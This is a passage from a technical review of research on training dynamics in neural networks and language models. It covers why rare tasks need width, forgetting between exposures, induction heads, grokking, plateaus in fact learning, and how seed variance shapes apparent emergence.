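One neuron would be enough to represent the rare task, but the network learns it only at a width of five. At width four, replacing the weakest common feature with the rare one would lower the loss by 0.050 but also raise it by 0.059. The fifth neuron learns the rare feature because this reduces the loss more than learning a fifth common feature would.

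A partial swap doesn't help. If training turns a neuron by an angle θ from the weakest common feature toward the rare one, the total loss changes by

(μ − u) · sin²θ

where μ is the utility of the common feature and u that of the rare one. The sign of this change is the same at every angle. The rare feature therefore either takes over the neuron completely or disappears from it, which makes the threshold sharp.

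The width a model needs to learn a rare task depends on how common the task is. The model would need a width of four if the task made up 6 percent of the examples, ten at 1 percent, and 32 at 0.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

The ranking does not depend on the number of examples, so longer training on the same mixture should not help a network learn the tasks it has left out. To check this, the researchers trained networks of several widths on 32 tasks of different frequencies for 100,000 steps, then extended some of the runs to 1 million. The loss on the tasks that a network had left out stayed close to what it would get by always predicting the average. When each task had one feature, a network needed a width of about *k* to learn the *k*th most common task, as predicted. When tasks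 also differed in how many features they needed, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

### How common tasks erase rare ones

The ranking describes the best solution for a given width, but gradient descent also has to find that solution. Even if a rare feature ranks high enough, the network may lose what it learned from one example of the feature before the next one appears.

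Huang and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron and two tasks. Let θ be the angle between the neuron's direction and the common task's feature. While θ is small, each training step on the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After a gap of G such steps, about e^(−2ηG) of the rare signal remains. With η = 0.01, about 37 percent remains after a gap of 50 steps, and less than 0.01 percent after 500.

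The same calculation shows why width helps. In a wider network, the rare task can start to take over the neuron with the weakest common feature, and steps on the common task restore a weak feature slowly. If that feature has strength *s*, the share that remains is e^(−2ηGs). For the common task in the table above, the weakest feature in a network of width N has a strength of 1/N². These are the results for 1,000 steps on the common task at η = 0.01:

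| Width | Strength of weakest common feature | Rare signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | almost none |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 29% |
| 10 | 1/100 | 82% |
| 20 | 1/400 | 95% |

A narrow network can get stuck in what Huang and colleagues call an "update-and-forget loop". Each example of the rare task moves the weights a little toward solving it, but gradient interference from the common task undoes the change before the next rare example arrives. A wide network keeps most of the change, so the effects of successive examples add up.

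They also prove an upper limit on the size of the common tasks' combined gradient, which shrinks as the network learns more of those tasks. A wide network can learn nearly all of them, so their gradient must become weak. A weak gradient doesn't distinguish wide networks from narrow ones, however, because the common tasks' average gradient is also zero once a narrow network has settled on the best solution it can represent for them. Wide and narrow networks differ in what happens after a rare example disturbs their solution to the common tasks.

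### Two invented tasks in OLMo models

Real language models have many layers, and their tasks share features, so Huang and colleagues tested the theory in ordinary pretraining. They trained five models with the OLMo architecture and called them 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, though the actual parameter counts range from 7 million to 4.7 billion. The models differ mainly in width, but the smallest also has 8 layers instead of 16. Training ran for about 50,000 batches, or up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of mostly web text.

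They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label token that indicates whether the first has the smaller number. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. They put half in the training data and tested on the other half, so a model had to work out something about the hidden numbers to do well.

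Limited storage can't explain failures in this experiment, because the order of 100 tokens contains only about 525 bits, far less than even the smallest model can store. The slow search for a sparse attention pattern, which Baherwani and colleagues consider the main bottleneck, is also an unlikely explanation. The examples came at the very start of a training sequence, so the model had only two earlier tokens to draw on when it predicted the third.

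The frequencies ranged from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they got both unseen pairs and those in the training data right. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies showed grokking, in which a model first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones.

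For the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also plotted task loss against loss on ordinary web text:

| Comparisons per batch | Exposures in 50,000 batches | Relationship between task loss and ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 500,000 to 5 million | Roughly the same curve for every model size |
| 1 | 50,000 | Lower task loss in larger models at equal ordinary loss |

At the higher frequencies, larger models mainly learned faster. At one comparison per batch, smaller models followed the larger ones at first, then leveled off one size after another. Larger models also reached a lower task loss with the same compute.

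This is an exception to Du and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes had the same scores on exams and word problems when their pretraining loss was the same. Loss may be a good guide only to skills that are common in the training data, because rare skills contribute little to the average loss.

The smaller models that failed at comparison were probably large enough to represent the task, because they followed the same curve as larger models when it was more common. The evidence is weaker for addition, which the smaller models did not learn at any frequency. The small models may also have been on a long plateau. Huang and colleagues extended training tenfold only for the regression networks, so a small OLMo model that leveled off by step 50,000 might have learned the task later.

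### The same exposures, further apart

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of exposures constant and changed only their spacing. They first did this with the regression networks, using the rarest of 32 tasks, which made up about 0.06 percent of the examples. They left this task out for a set number of steps, then put all the missing examples into one batch of 512. That batch contained about 20 examples of the rare task after a gap of 64 steps and about 400 after a gap of 1,280 steps.

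Every network learned less of the rare task as the gap between batches containing it grew, and the drop was largest in narrow networks. In a narrow network, the signal for the rare task rose with each of these batches and fell almost to zero before the next. A wide network kept enough of the signal that the next batch could add to it.

They then repeated the test in OLMo pretraining with the comparison task, adding one example to every batch, 10 to every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. The shorter gaps gave almost identical results, but longer gaps raised the task loss.

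All these schedules should have worked equally well if a model needed only a certain number of exposures. Gu and colleagues had already shown that whether a model learns from 400 exposures can depend on the mixing ratio. Here the mixing ratio was the same too, so the number of exposures and the mixing ratio together don't determine what a model learns. The utility ranking can't explain the difference either, because it depends only on a task's long-run frequency. The timing of the exposures must matter, and the obvious candidate explanation is that the model forgets between them.

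Some of the extra loss with longer gaps could come from having fewer useful updates. Longer gaps came with larger groups of examples, so fewer updates included the task. A batch with 100 examples doesn't move the weights 100 times as far as a batch with one, because Adam rescales each update and the training program for the regression networks also capped the size of the gradient. Having fewer updates can't fully explain the regression results, because the rare signal faded between batches and faded faster in narrow networks on the same schedule. For the OLMo models, the effects of fading and of fewer updates are harder to separate.

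Other studies also find that timing matters:

- **Repeated text.** Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated web text with identical repeat counts. Repeating each portion several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats across training, raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. This agrees with the OLMo result, since the schedules with long gaps also bunched the examples together. But it concerns average loss, not a rare skill.
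- **Scheduled review.** In *When to Review* (2026), a small language model continued pretraining on Wikipedia while reviewing older material. With the same total amount of review, scheduling the reviews instead of choosing them at random raised accuracy on old knowledge by 23.8 percentage points. The schedule also affected which examples came up more often, so this was not purely an effect of timing.
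- **Single documents.** *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes what happened when researchers inserted single copies of documents into the training of OLMo 2. At the end of training, early documents were about as detectable as late ones, which might suggest that the model forgot nothing. But the late documents arrived when the learning rate was low. Measurements during training showed that later updates overwrote most of the trace of each document.

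The last result is the most relevant to the forgetting explanation because it tracks the effect of one exposure through ordinary pretraining. It also shows that a test at the end of training can miss forgetting entirely.

### Measurements inside the models

Huang and colleagues looked for the features a model would need for each task. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's output that encodes each token's place in the hidden order. When they copied the value along this direction from one example into another, the model's answer changed to match in 96 percent of cases, so the model was evidently using this direction.

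Networks that learn modular addition usually represent numbers as positions on circles. As a number increases, its position moves around different circles at different speeds, called Fourier modes. Huang and colleagues counted the modes in each layer that individually explained more than twice as much of the variation as they would if all modes were equally strong.

Both kinds of feature were clearer in larger models and in models that saw the task more often, and they accompanied high accuracy on unseen pairs. Small models therefore lacked the feature, rather than having it but failing to turn it into an answer. This doesn't establish why they lacked it, because Huang and colleagues tested the different model sizes on the comparison task at ten examples per batch, a frequency at which larger models mainly seemed to learn faster.

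They tested the interference explanation more directly by comparing gradients in runs that added 100 of the task's comparisons to every hundredth batch. For the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the task, they compared the direction in which the task alone would move the weights with the direction in which ordinary text would move them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

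The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20M model, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1B model, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore kept moving the small model's weights back and forth along the task direction, but hardly moved the large model's weights along it. When a batch contained comparisons, its full gradient had a similarity of 0.08 to the task direction in the 1B model and 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, with or without comparisons.

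Much of this difference may come from width, because random directions overlap more in a space with fewer dimensions. The hidden layers of the 1B model are about 11 times wider, so if the researchers used the same number of neurons in each model, chance overlaps should be about 3.3 times larger in the 20M model. The measured standard deviation was 4.5 times larger. This fits the interference explanation, because it means greater width reduces collisions between tasks without any special organization inside the model.

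However, the measurements show overlap more clearly than erasure. A positive similarity means that a training step on ordinary text would, to a first approximation, also lower the loss on the comparison task. The similarity was positive on average in the 20M model, so ordinary text was not systematically undoing what the model learned about the task. Its effect looks more like noise that drowns out a weak signal. The best evidence that common tasks erase rare ones still comes from the regression networks.

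### Limits of the theory and later work

Huang and colleagues present their explanation as complementing others. In their view, expressive limits determine what a network can represent, larger models need fewer examples, and competition between tasks explains why a network fails to learn something it could represent. They did not test models larger than 4B parameters or tasks at extreme frequencies, and they varied task complexity only in the regression networks.

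The theory also assumes that tasks share no features and that each input identifies its task. Real skills overlap, so training on a common skill can help with a rare one. For example, a model that has learned to compare prices may need very few examples to learn to compare populations. The theory would then overestimate the width required, and the rare skill's own frequency would poorly predict whether the model learns it.

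No one appears to have repeated the OLMo experiments or published a rebuttal since May 2026. The closest follow-up is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, which shares an author with the original paper. In its experiments, a 163-million-parameter model learned to compare the areas of countries only when the share of synthetic comparisons in its training data exceeded a threshold between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. Among the released OLMo 2 models, which trained on natural text alone, the 1B and 7B models never learned the task, the 13B model learned it after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model learned it after about 400 billion.

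The paper concludes that the 1B and 7B models lack the capacity for the task. Both are large enough to represent a solution, since a model with about a fortieth of the 7B model's parameters learned the task from more concentrated data. A lack of storage is also implausible, because ranking the 215 countries in the test by area takes only about 1,400 bits. The remaining explanations are competition with the rest of the data, as Huang and colleagues propose, or a plateau that the 7B model had not yet left. A single training run at each size is not enough to distinguish between them.

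Fine-tuning studies have found mixed evidence that larger models forget less. Marek and colleagues took models with the same pretraining loss and trained them on new data. The larger models forgot less of the old data, and among models of the same size, those pretrained the longest forgot more. Both findings fit the idea that a network with spare capacity can learn new things without overwriting old ones. But penalizing changes to the model's predictions on old data reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

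*CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and forgetting when developers train finished models further, although smaller models forgot some abilities more. It pooled models from families with different data and training methods, which could obscure an effect of size. Still, wide networks' advantage in retaining a rare task during pretraining may not carry over to every later stage of training.

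## What forms inside a model before a sudden improvement

When performance stays flat for thousands of steps and then jumps, researchers can search saved checkpoints for what changed inside the model. They can also supply the new component early, or block it, and see whether the timing of the jump changes. These interventions are the most direct test of the training-dynamics explanation.

### Induction heads

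Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that a mechanism for continuing repeated text formed abruptly. It relies on the same pair of attention patterns as the associative recall task described earlier. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Dursley" and later repeats "Mr". One head has already linked each token to the one before it, so a second head in a later layer, called an induction head, can find what followed "Mr" last time and raise its probability.

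To measure how well models use earlier text, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to appear as a small bump in the average loss. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursley" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

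One-layer models never made this jump. An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer of ordinary width can't represent one. Olsson and colleagues removed this limit by changing the architecture so that each head could match on a blend of a token and the one before it. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models did so sooner than usual. This is stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed whether and when the capability appeared by making the mechanism easier to form. They also deleted heads from small trained models and found that, in models without feed-forward networks, almost all the benefit of earlier text came from induction heads.

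For large models, they had only correlations, based on as few as 15 checkpoints. They point out that some other change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. Later work supports this caution. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that some induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, and that function vector heads become the main mechanism for learning from examples in the prompt. The survey also describes controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behavior gradually, and only their combined effect looked abrupt.

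Researchers can now predict roughly when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, induction heads should form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in Pythia, they should form after about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. The second model would have seen 18 times as much text by then, so a fixed number of exposures can't explain the timing. Model size made no significant difference, and three random seeds gave similar results.

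Whether induction heads form still depends on the data. With sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, none formed in a billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues also found an approximate boundary for when the heads form, which depends on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second.

In this formula, doubling the context length C cuts the number of steps by about 35 percent. By contrast, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time grows with the square of the context length in a minimal artificial task. Longer passages of ordinary text contain more repeated pairs and provide more predictions per update, which probably outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right token.

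### Grokking

Researchers at OpenAI first described grokking in 2022. They trained small networks repeatedly on the same arithmetic examples, and the networks memorized these long before they could solve new ones.

In later work on modular addition, summarized by Barez and colleagues, researchers worked out the algorithm in the finished network and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. It had grown gradually while test accuracy was flat. Accuracy jumped when this general algorithm became dominant and training removed the memorized answers. One explanation is that training favors the general algorithm over memorization because it is more efficient under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But weight decay isn't essential. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model that can grok without it. In that model, the delay depends jointly on the starting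 weights, the strength of the signal, any regularization, and the number of examples relative to the dimension of the data.

A grokking network already has a low training loss and is slow only to generalize, unlike the networks on plateaus in the rest of this section, which do not yet do well even on their training data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that this definition of grokking needs adapting for language models, because they see most examples only once and train on a mixture of very different data.

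In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tracked when models were exposed to particular phrases. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and found the shortest phrase that captures the contrast in each pair. They observed delayed generalization for five grammatical phenomena. After the delay, directions in the models' internal vectors predicted more accurately whether a sentence was grammatical. This suggests that pretraining has something like grokking, but Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining.

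### Three phases in learning facts

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) is the study of facts that is most informative about plateaus. The researchers trained a 44-million-parameter transformer only on invented biographies, much like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute and, for each person, kept five of them out of training. They tested the model on those five templates, so it had to know the fact rather than repeat a sentence from training.

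Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are.
2. Its performance then stayed on a plateau, at the level of an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual. From the number of cities, companies and other values on the researchers' lists, this corresponds to a loss of about 6.8 per attribute.
3. Finally, it began to learn which values belong to which person.

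The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The same three phases appeared at other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

### One plateau, two explanations

An exposure threshold would make the plateau grow in proportion to the number of people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each batch contains 128 biographies and that the plateau lasts 2,000 steps for 16,000 people. Each person then appears 16 times on average before it ends. With 32,000 people and a plateau of 4,000 steps, the average is again 16. There is also a good statistical reason to expect such a threshold, since a model has to see several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes stay the same. Zucchet and colleagues regard the near-proportional growth as support for this explanation.

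Training dynamics could produce the same result. In a trained model, early layers combine the parts of a person's name, feed-forward networks look up the stored facts about that person, and a late attention layer retrieves the one needed to complete the sentence. Until that late layer attends to the name, errors in predicting a birthplace mostly lead to changes at irrelevant tokens, so the feed-forward networks get only a weak signal about what to store. With more people in the data, each name recurs less often, so this attention pattern could also take longer to form.

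To separate learning where to attend from learning the facts, Zucchet and colleagues trained a reference model and saved its checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those a saved checkpoint produced on the same text. When the checkpoint came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and began learning facts right away.

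Patterns from the plateau also helped, and later ones helped more. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended to words that indicate the type of attribute, such as "was born in", but little to the name.

In the patched run, each person appeared as often as before, but the model could start storing facts without first needing the exposures from the plateau. In normal training, it needs many of those exposures to learn where to attend, a skill that applies to every person in the data. The reference model also needed them to develop its patterns, so the exposure explanation is partly right. But the threshold seems to apply mainly to learning this shared skill, rather than to learning each fact.

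If so, a model should be able to develop the mechanism on a few people and then use it for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues first made some people more common than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. The plateau was shortest at exponents between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and an exponent of 0.7, the most common person appears about 700 times as often as under even sampling, and the rarest about a third as often. This result alone doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the most common people would also reach an exposure threshold sooner.

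A warm-up schedule, in which the model trained on a subset of people first and on everyone afterward, gives better evidence. The model learned more facts about the whole population than it did under even sampling, especially when the population was large. People outside the subset had fewer exposures this way, so this result would not be expected if each fact needed a fixed number of exposures.

Fine-tuning also showed that the attention patterns and the stored facts are separate. Training a finished model on facts about new people damaged its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, but barely changed its attention patterns.

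A recurrent network showed the same three phases, so the plateau does not depend on attention. The more general obstacle seems to be getting the error signal to the part of the network that handles the name. Most of these experiments used a single seed per setting, although the first ones used five and their results varied little.

### Transplanting attention patterns in Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar bottlenecks in the Pythia runs described at the start. Besides repeating a string, they tested three other tasks:

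- completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, such as "tion" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away.

A task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the correct next token was the most likely one. As with repetition, the timing varied between runs, and larger models learned earlier on average. Word completion appeared early even in small models, but most runs with about 124 million parameters or fewer failed to name the recipient.

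The researchers then compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it. They gave both the same prompt and copied the attention pattern of one head at a time from the later model into the earlier one. This showed which heads' patterns most raised the probability of the correct token. Copying the patterns of up to 16 of these heads together recovered most of the later model's performance without changing the earlier model's weights.

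On the repetition task, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy. On the recipient task, one head shifted much of its attention from "John" to "Mary" when the model began to answer correctly.

A limit of 16 heads is generous for the smaller models. Pythia has 384 heads at 410 million parameters but 48 at 70 million, where 16 would be a third of the total. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement, which favors a positive result.

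They used one prompt per task because different prompts of the same type succeeded at different times. As a check, they found the 16 most important heads for several repetition prompts in seven runs of the largest model. Two sets overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for randomly chosen heads. In the weakest case, the overlap was only 1.4 times chance. So the model uses some of the same heads for different prompts, but success on a single prompt does not show when it has learned the general skill.

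### Supplying the right pattern during training

A transplant into a finished checkpoint shows what was missing from it. To test whether that absence slows learning too, researchers have to intervene during training, which is easier in artificial tasks where the correct pattern is known.

One such task is Baherwani and colleagues' parity task, described earlier, which they call a linear map. Each of its 16 output bits is the parity of a particular subset of 16 random input bits. The average loss fell in a series of sudden drops. In the drop they examined, the network learned one output bit just as two of its heads began to focus on the relevant inputs. The order in which the network learned the output bits varied with the random seed.

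They then added a bias that pushed every head toward the correct inputs, and the network learned almost immediately. In the version with eight relevant inputs per output, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but biased training converged in under 1,000. The bias shows the network which inputs matter, so it only has to learn how to combine them, which turns out to be easy.

MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions using a fixed, learned rule instead of attention, learned the original 16-bit task about ten times faster than a transformer without any such help. It also made progress on a 32-bit version, where the transformer stayed on its plateau, but it did worse on the colored-cell task described earlier. The number of examples a network needs therefore depends on both the pattern and how easily the network's architecture can find it.

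The bias follows an earlier experiment by Gopalani and Hu. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. The share of attention on the relevant numbers was already rising while the loss was nearly flat. Multiplying that attention by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. They also tested whether supplying other parts of the solution would help.

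They then restarted training with different parts of the network fixed at their final values:

| Part supplied from the start | Effect on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and token embeddings | No significant plateau |
| Feed-forward network | Plateau remains |
| Token embeddings and output layer | Plateau remains |

The embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Only supplying the correct attention removed the plateau, which is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this task.

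On the plateau, the network's outputs were highly repetitive, and its internal vectors at different positions were almost parallel. Gopalani and Hu saw the same signs early in the pretraining of real language models. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average cosine similarity between these vectors fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This doesn't show that attention holds back any particular skill in that model.

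### Useful features that form while the loss is flat

Models develop more than attention patterns on a plateau. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten problems, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. They used each example at most once, so the models could not first memorize a training set as in grokking. On six of the problems, the best achievable loss changed slowly as training compute increased and then fell sharply. Loss also dropped sharply within individual runs and when the researchers kept model size fixed and added data.

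Standard algorithms for these problems produce intermediate results, such as the carries in addition. Naidu and colleagues looked for these results with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a value from a network's internal vectors. Before the loss fell sharply, probes could already predict some of these values much better than they could from a network with random weights. Naidu and colleagues call the values that probes could predict this early "quiet features", and they include the carries for the first few digits.

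A probe can find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore removed the direction that each probe had found and measured the loss again, with a random direction for comparison:

| Task | Value removed | Loss before | Loss after | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | almost 0 | 0.031 | almost 0 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
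| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | almost 0 | 0.789 | almost 0 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum of consecutive numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Breadth-first graph search | Points waiting for a visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of these values clearly matter to the network's answers. But losses were low before removal, which shows that the researchers tested networks that had already learned the tasks. The results therefore show that successful networks use these features, but not that a network has to form them early to improve later. Many quiet features also became harder to detect in the runs with the most compute, perhaps because those networks had switched to another representation.

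Naidu and colleagues suggest that the features have little effect on loss at first because a correct answer needs all of them together. This resembles the argument about all-or-nothing metrics, except that here the continuous loss is nearly flat too. Some jumps occurred at a fixed model size, which is evidence against a minimum size as the cause of every jump. The results don't separate data exposure from training dynamics, because training made only one pass through the data.

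### Does the missing pattern cause the delay?

A task such as repeating a string mostly requires finding the right token to copy, so transplanting the correct attention pattern into an earlier checkpoint nearly does the task for the model. The success of the transplants implies that the rest of the earlier checkpoint could already use the pattern, but it does not explain why the pattern took so long to form. The other parts may also have formed only shortly before the pattern, because Pythia's checkpoints late in training are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart.

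The biography experiment is less open to this objection, because attending to a name is different from having learned where that person was born. The reference model's patterns from late in the plateau also sped up learning, even though the model had learned almost nothing about individuals by then, so leaked facts are unlikely to explain the speedup.

Barez and colleagues describe an intervention in the opposite direction, which suppressed attention heads that follow grammatical structure in masked language models (models that fill in missing words). These heads form before scores on a grammar test improve, and suppressing them delayed the improvement. Together with the results on induction heads and sums, this makes it likely that slow learning of attention causes some plateaus rather than merely coinciding with them.

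A model may also have a useful mechanism and still fail a particular test. Baherwani and colleagues trained some 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps with Pythia's batch size and sequence length. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should have formed within about 400 steps. The models learned to complete a word from earlier in the text, but none could repeat the test string by the end of training. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the different training text may be responsible. They also suggest that models learn separately how to carry out an algorithm and when to apply it.

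All of these capabilities are simple, and most of the interventions used models with less than 1 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that a missing attention pattern delays success on word problems or exam questions. Nearly all the evidence is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers identify a mechanism in the finished model and trace it back through earlier checkpoints. A harder test would be to use a partly formed mechanism to predict when a capability will appear.

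### Why larger models may get there sooner

All sizes of Pythia trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain why the larger models learned the attention patterns sooner. It might explain such a difference in other model families, because developers often train larger models for longer. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that some emergent abilities come from that extra training time.

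Larger size did not always help. It made no significant difference to when induction heads formed, and the biography plateau depended more on the data than on whether the model had 44 million or 400 million parameters. One possible reason is that induction helps predict ordinary text so often that models of every size learn it within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. If so, size would matter mainly for patterns that are harder to find or less often useful.

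Where size does help, it may be because more heads give more chances of finding the pattern, as Baherwani and colleagues suggest. If each head had the same independent chance of finding it, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which has eight times as many heads as the 70-million-parameter model, would find it eight times sooner on average. The real relationship is probably more complicated, because several heads often have to learn complementary patterns, and Pythia's larger models are also wider and mostly deeper.

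## Training the same model from many random seeds

Ten Pythia runs per size are enough to show that some seeds fail where others succeed, but too few to measure how the chance of success changes with size. Zhao and colleagues trained up to 250 copies of a small model at each of several sizes, changing only the seed between copies of the same size. They conclude that when a skill seems to appear suddenly at one size, the share of runs that learn it may have been growing gradually with size.

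### How one run per size can mislead

Suppose 30 percent of runs learn a skill at the smallest of three model sizes, 45 percent at the middle size and 60 percent at the largest. A failed run scores 5 percent on the test and a successful run scores 90 percent. The average over many runs rises steadily, from about 31 to 43 to 56 percent. But the median score is 5 percent at the first two sizes, where most runs fail, and 90 percent at the third, where most succeed.

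A researcher who trains one model at each size will get one of these results:

| Result across the three sizes | Chance |
|---|---|
| Jump between the middle and largest size | 23% |
| Jump between the smallest and middle size | 19% |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 35% |
| All three models fail | 15% |
| All three models succeed | 8% |

About two researchers in five would see a clean jump, and they would disagree about where it was. Using the same seed at every size doesn't fix this, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each point on the curve is still a separate random draw.

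### Adding and counting beyond the training lengths

Zhao and colleagues used two tasks that test whether a model can handle longer problems than it saw in training. In the addition task, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on sums with 40 digits. They wrote the answer starting from the last digit, with markers to show which digits belong together. In the counting task, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It was trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The researchers used 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting.

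At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did badly. As models got wider or deeper, the most common score on the addition task rose abruptly at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs scoring above 20 percent changed more smoothly. On the counting task, the failed cluster disappeared at the largest sizes, but on the addition task some runs failed at every size tested.

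They used two measures from the developers of BIG-Bench to find out how different a single-seed curve can look. Both divide the total rise in score by the typical change in score between neighboring model sizes. Linearity uses the root mean square of these changes, and breakthroughness uses their median size. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 84 percent have a linearity of about 2 and a breakthroughness of 83, while five scores that rise evenly from 1 to 84 percent get 4 on both measures. On the counting task, seed 93 had the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear one. These are the extremes among 250 seeds, so they illustrate what can happen by chance rather than typical results.

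A mixture of failed and successful runs can also make larger models look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models without making them deeper, average accuracy fell over part of the range and then recovered. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving throughout. Someone with only a few runs per size could easily have mistaken the fall for a loss of ability.

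### The minimum size and the size at which most runs succeed

Highly successful addition runs first appeared at three layers when models had eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer when models had six layers. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so a curve with one run per size would usually jump at those larger sizes.

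At the minimum size, the successful cluster appeared abruptly between one tested size and the next, already well separated from the failures. Scores did not rise gradually beforehand. The paper is not entirely consistent about where this happens. An appendix includes a depth of two layers among those at which addition results were most clearly split, so the true minimum may be one layer lower than the main text suggests.

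On the counting task, one-layer models of every width always failed on the longer sequences, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on. This looks like an expressive limit, similar to the one that keeps ordinary one-layer transformers from forming induction heads. But one-layer models might also be able to represent a solution that gradient descent almost never finds. Even if all 250 runs at a given size fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

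With fewer runs, it is much harder to find the smallest model size that can learn a skill. At a size where one run in ten succeeds, a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success. Published curves with one run per size can therefore show that a given size is sufficient, but a failed run at a smaller size is only weak evidence that the skill requires a larger model.

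### Why the clusters remain under continuous scoring

All-or-nothing scoring could in principle have created these clusters, because it exaggerates small differences in accuracy per digit on sums this long.

Zhao and colleagues therefore scored each answer by the loss on its worst token and averaged this over the test problems. They chose the worst token because one wrong digit makes a long sum wrong but hardly changes the average loss across its tokens. This score varies continuously with the model's predictions, so a smooth range of ability across seeds should give a smooth range of scores. The addition runs still formed two clusters. A continuous scale can bunch values at one end, but clusters also appeared when they used the worst token's probability instead of its loss, which makes it less likely that the choice of scale created them. In counting, the failed runs were more spread out,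 and the split was less clear.

This is probably because the runs learned different procedures. All of them converged on the shorter problems, but fitting the training data did not require a procedure that also works on longer ones. Some runs learned a procedure that does and others learned one that fails as length increases, with few in between.

### Reinitialized Qwen2.5 models

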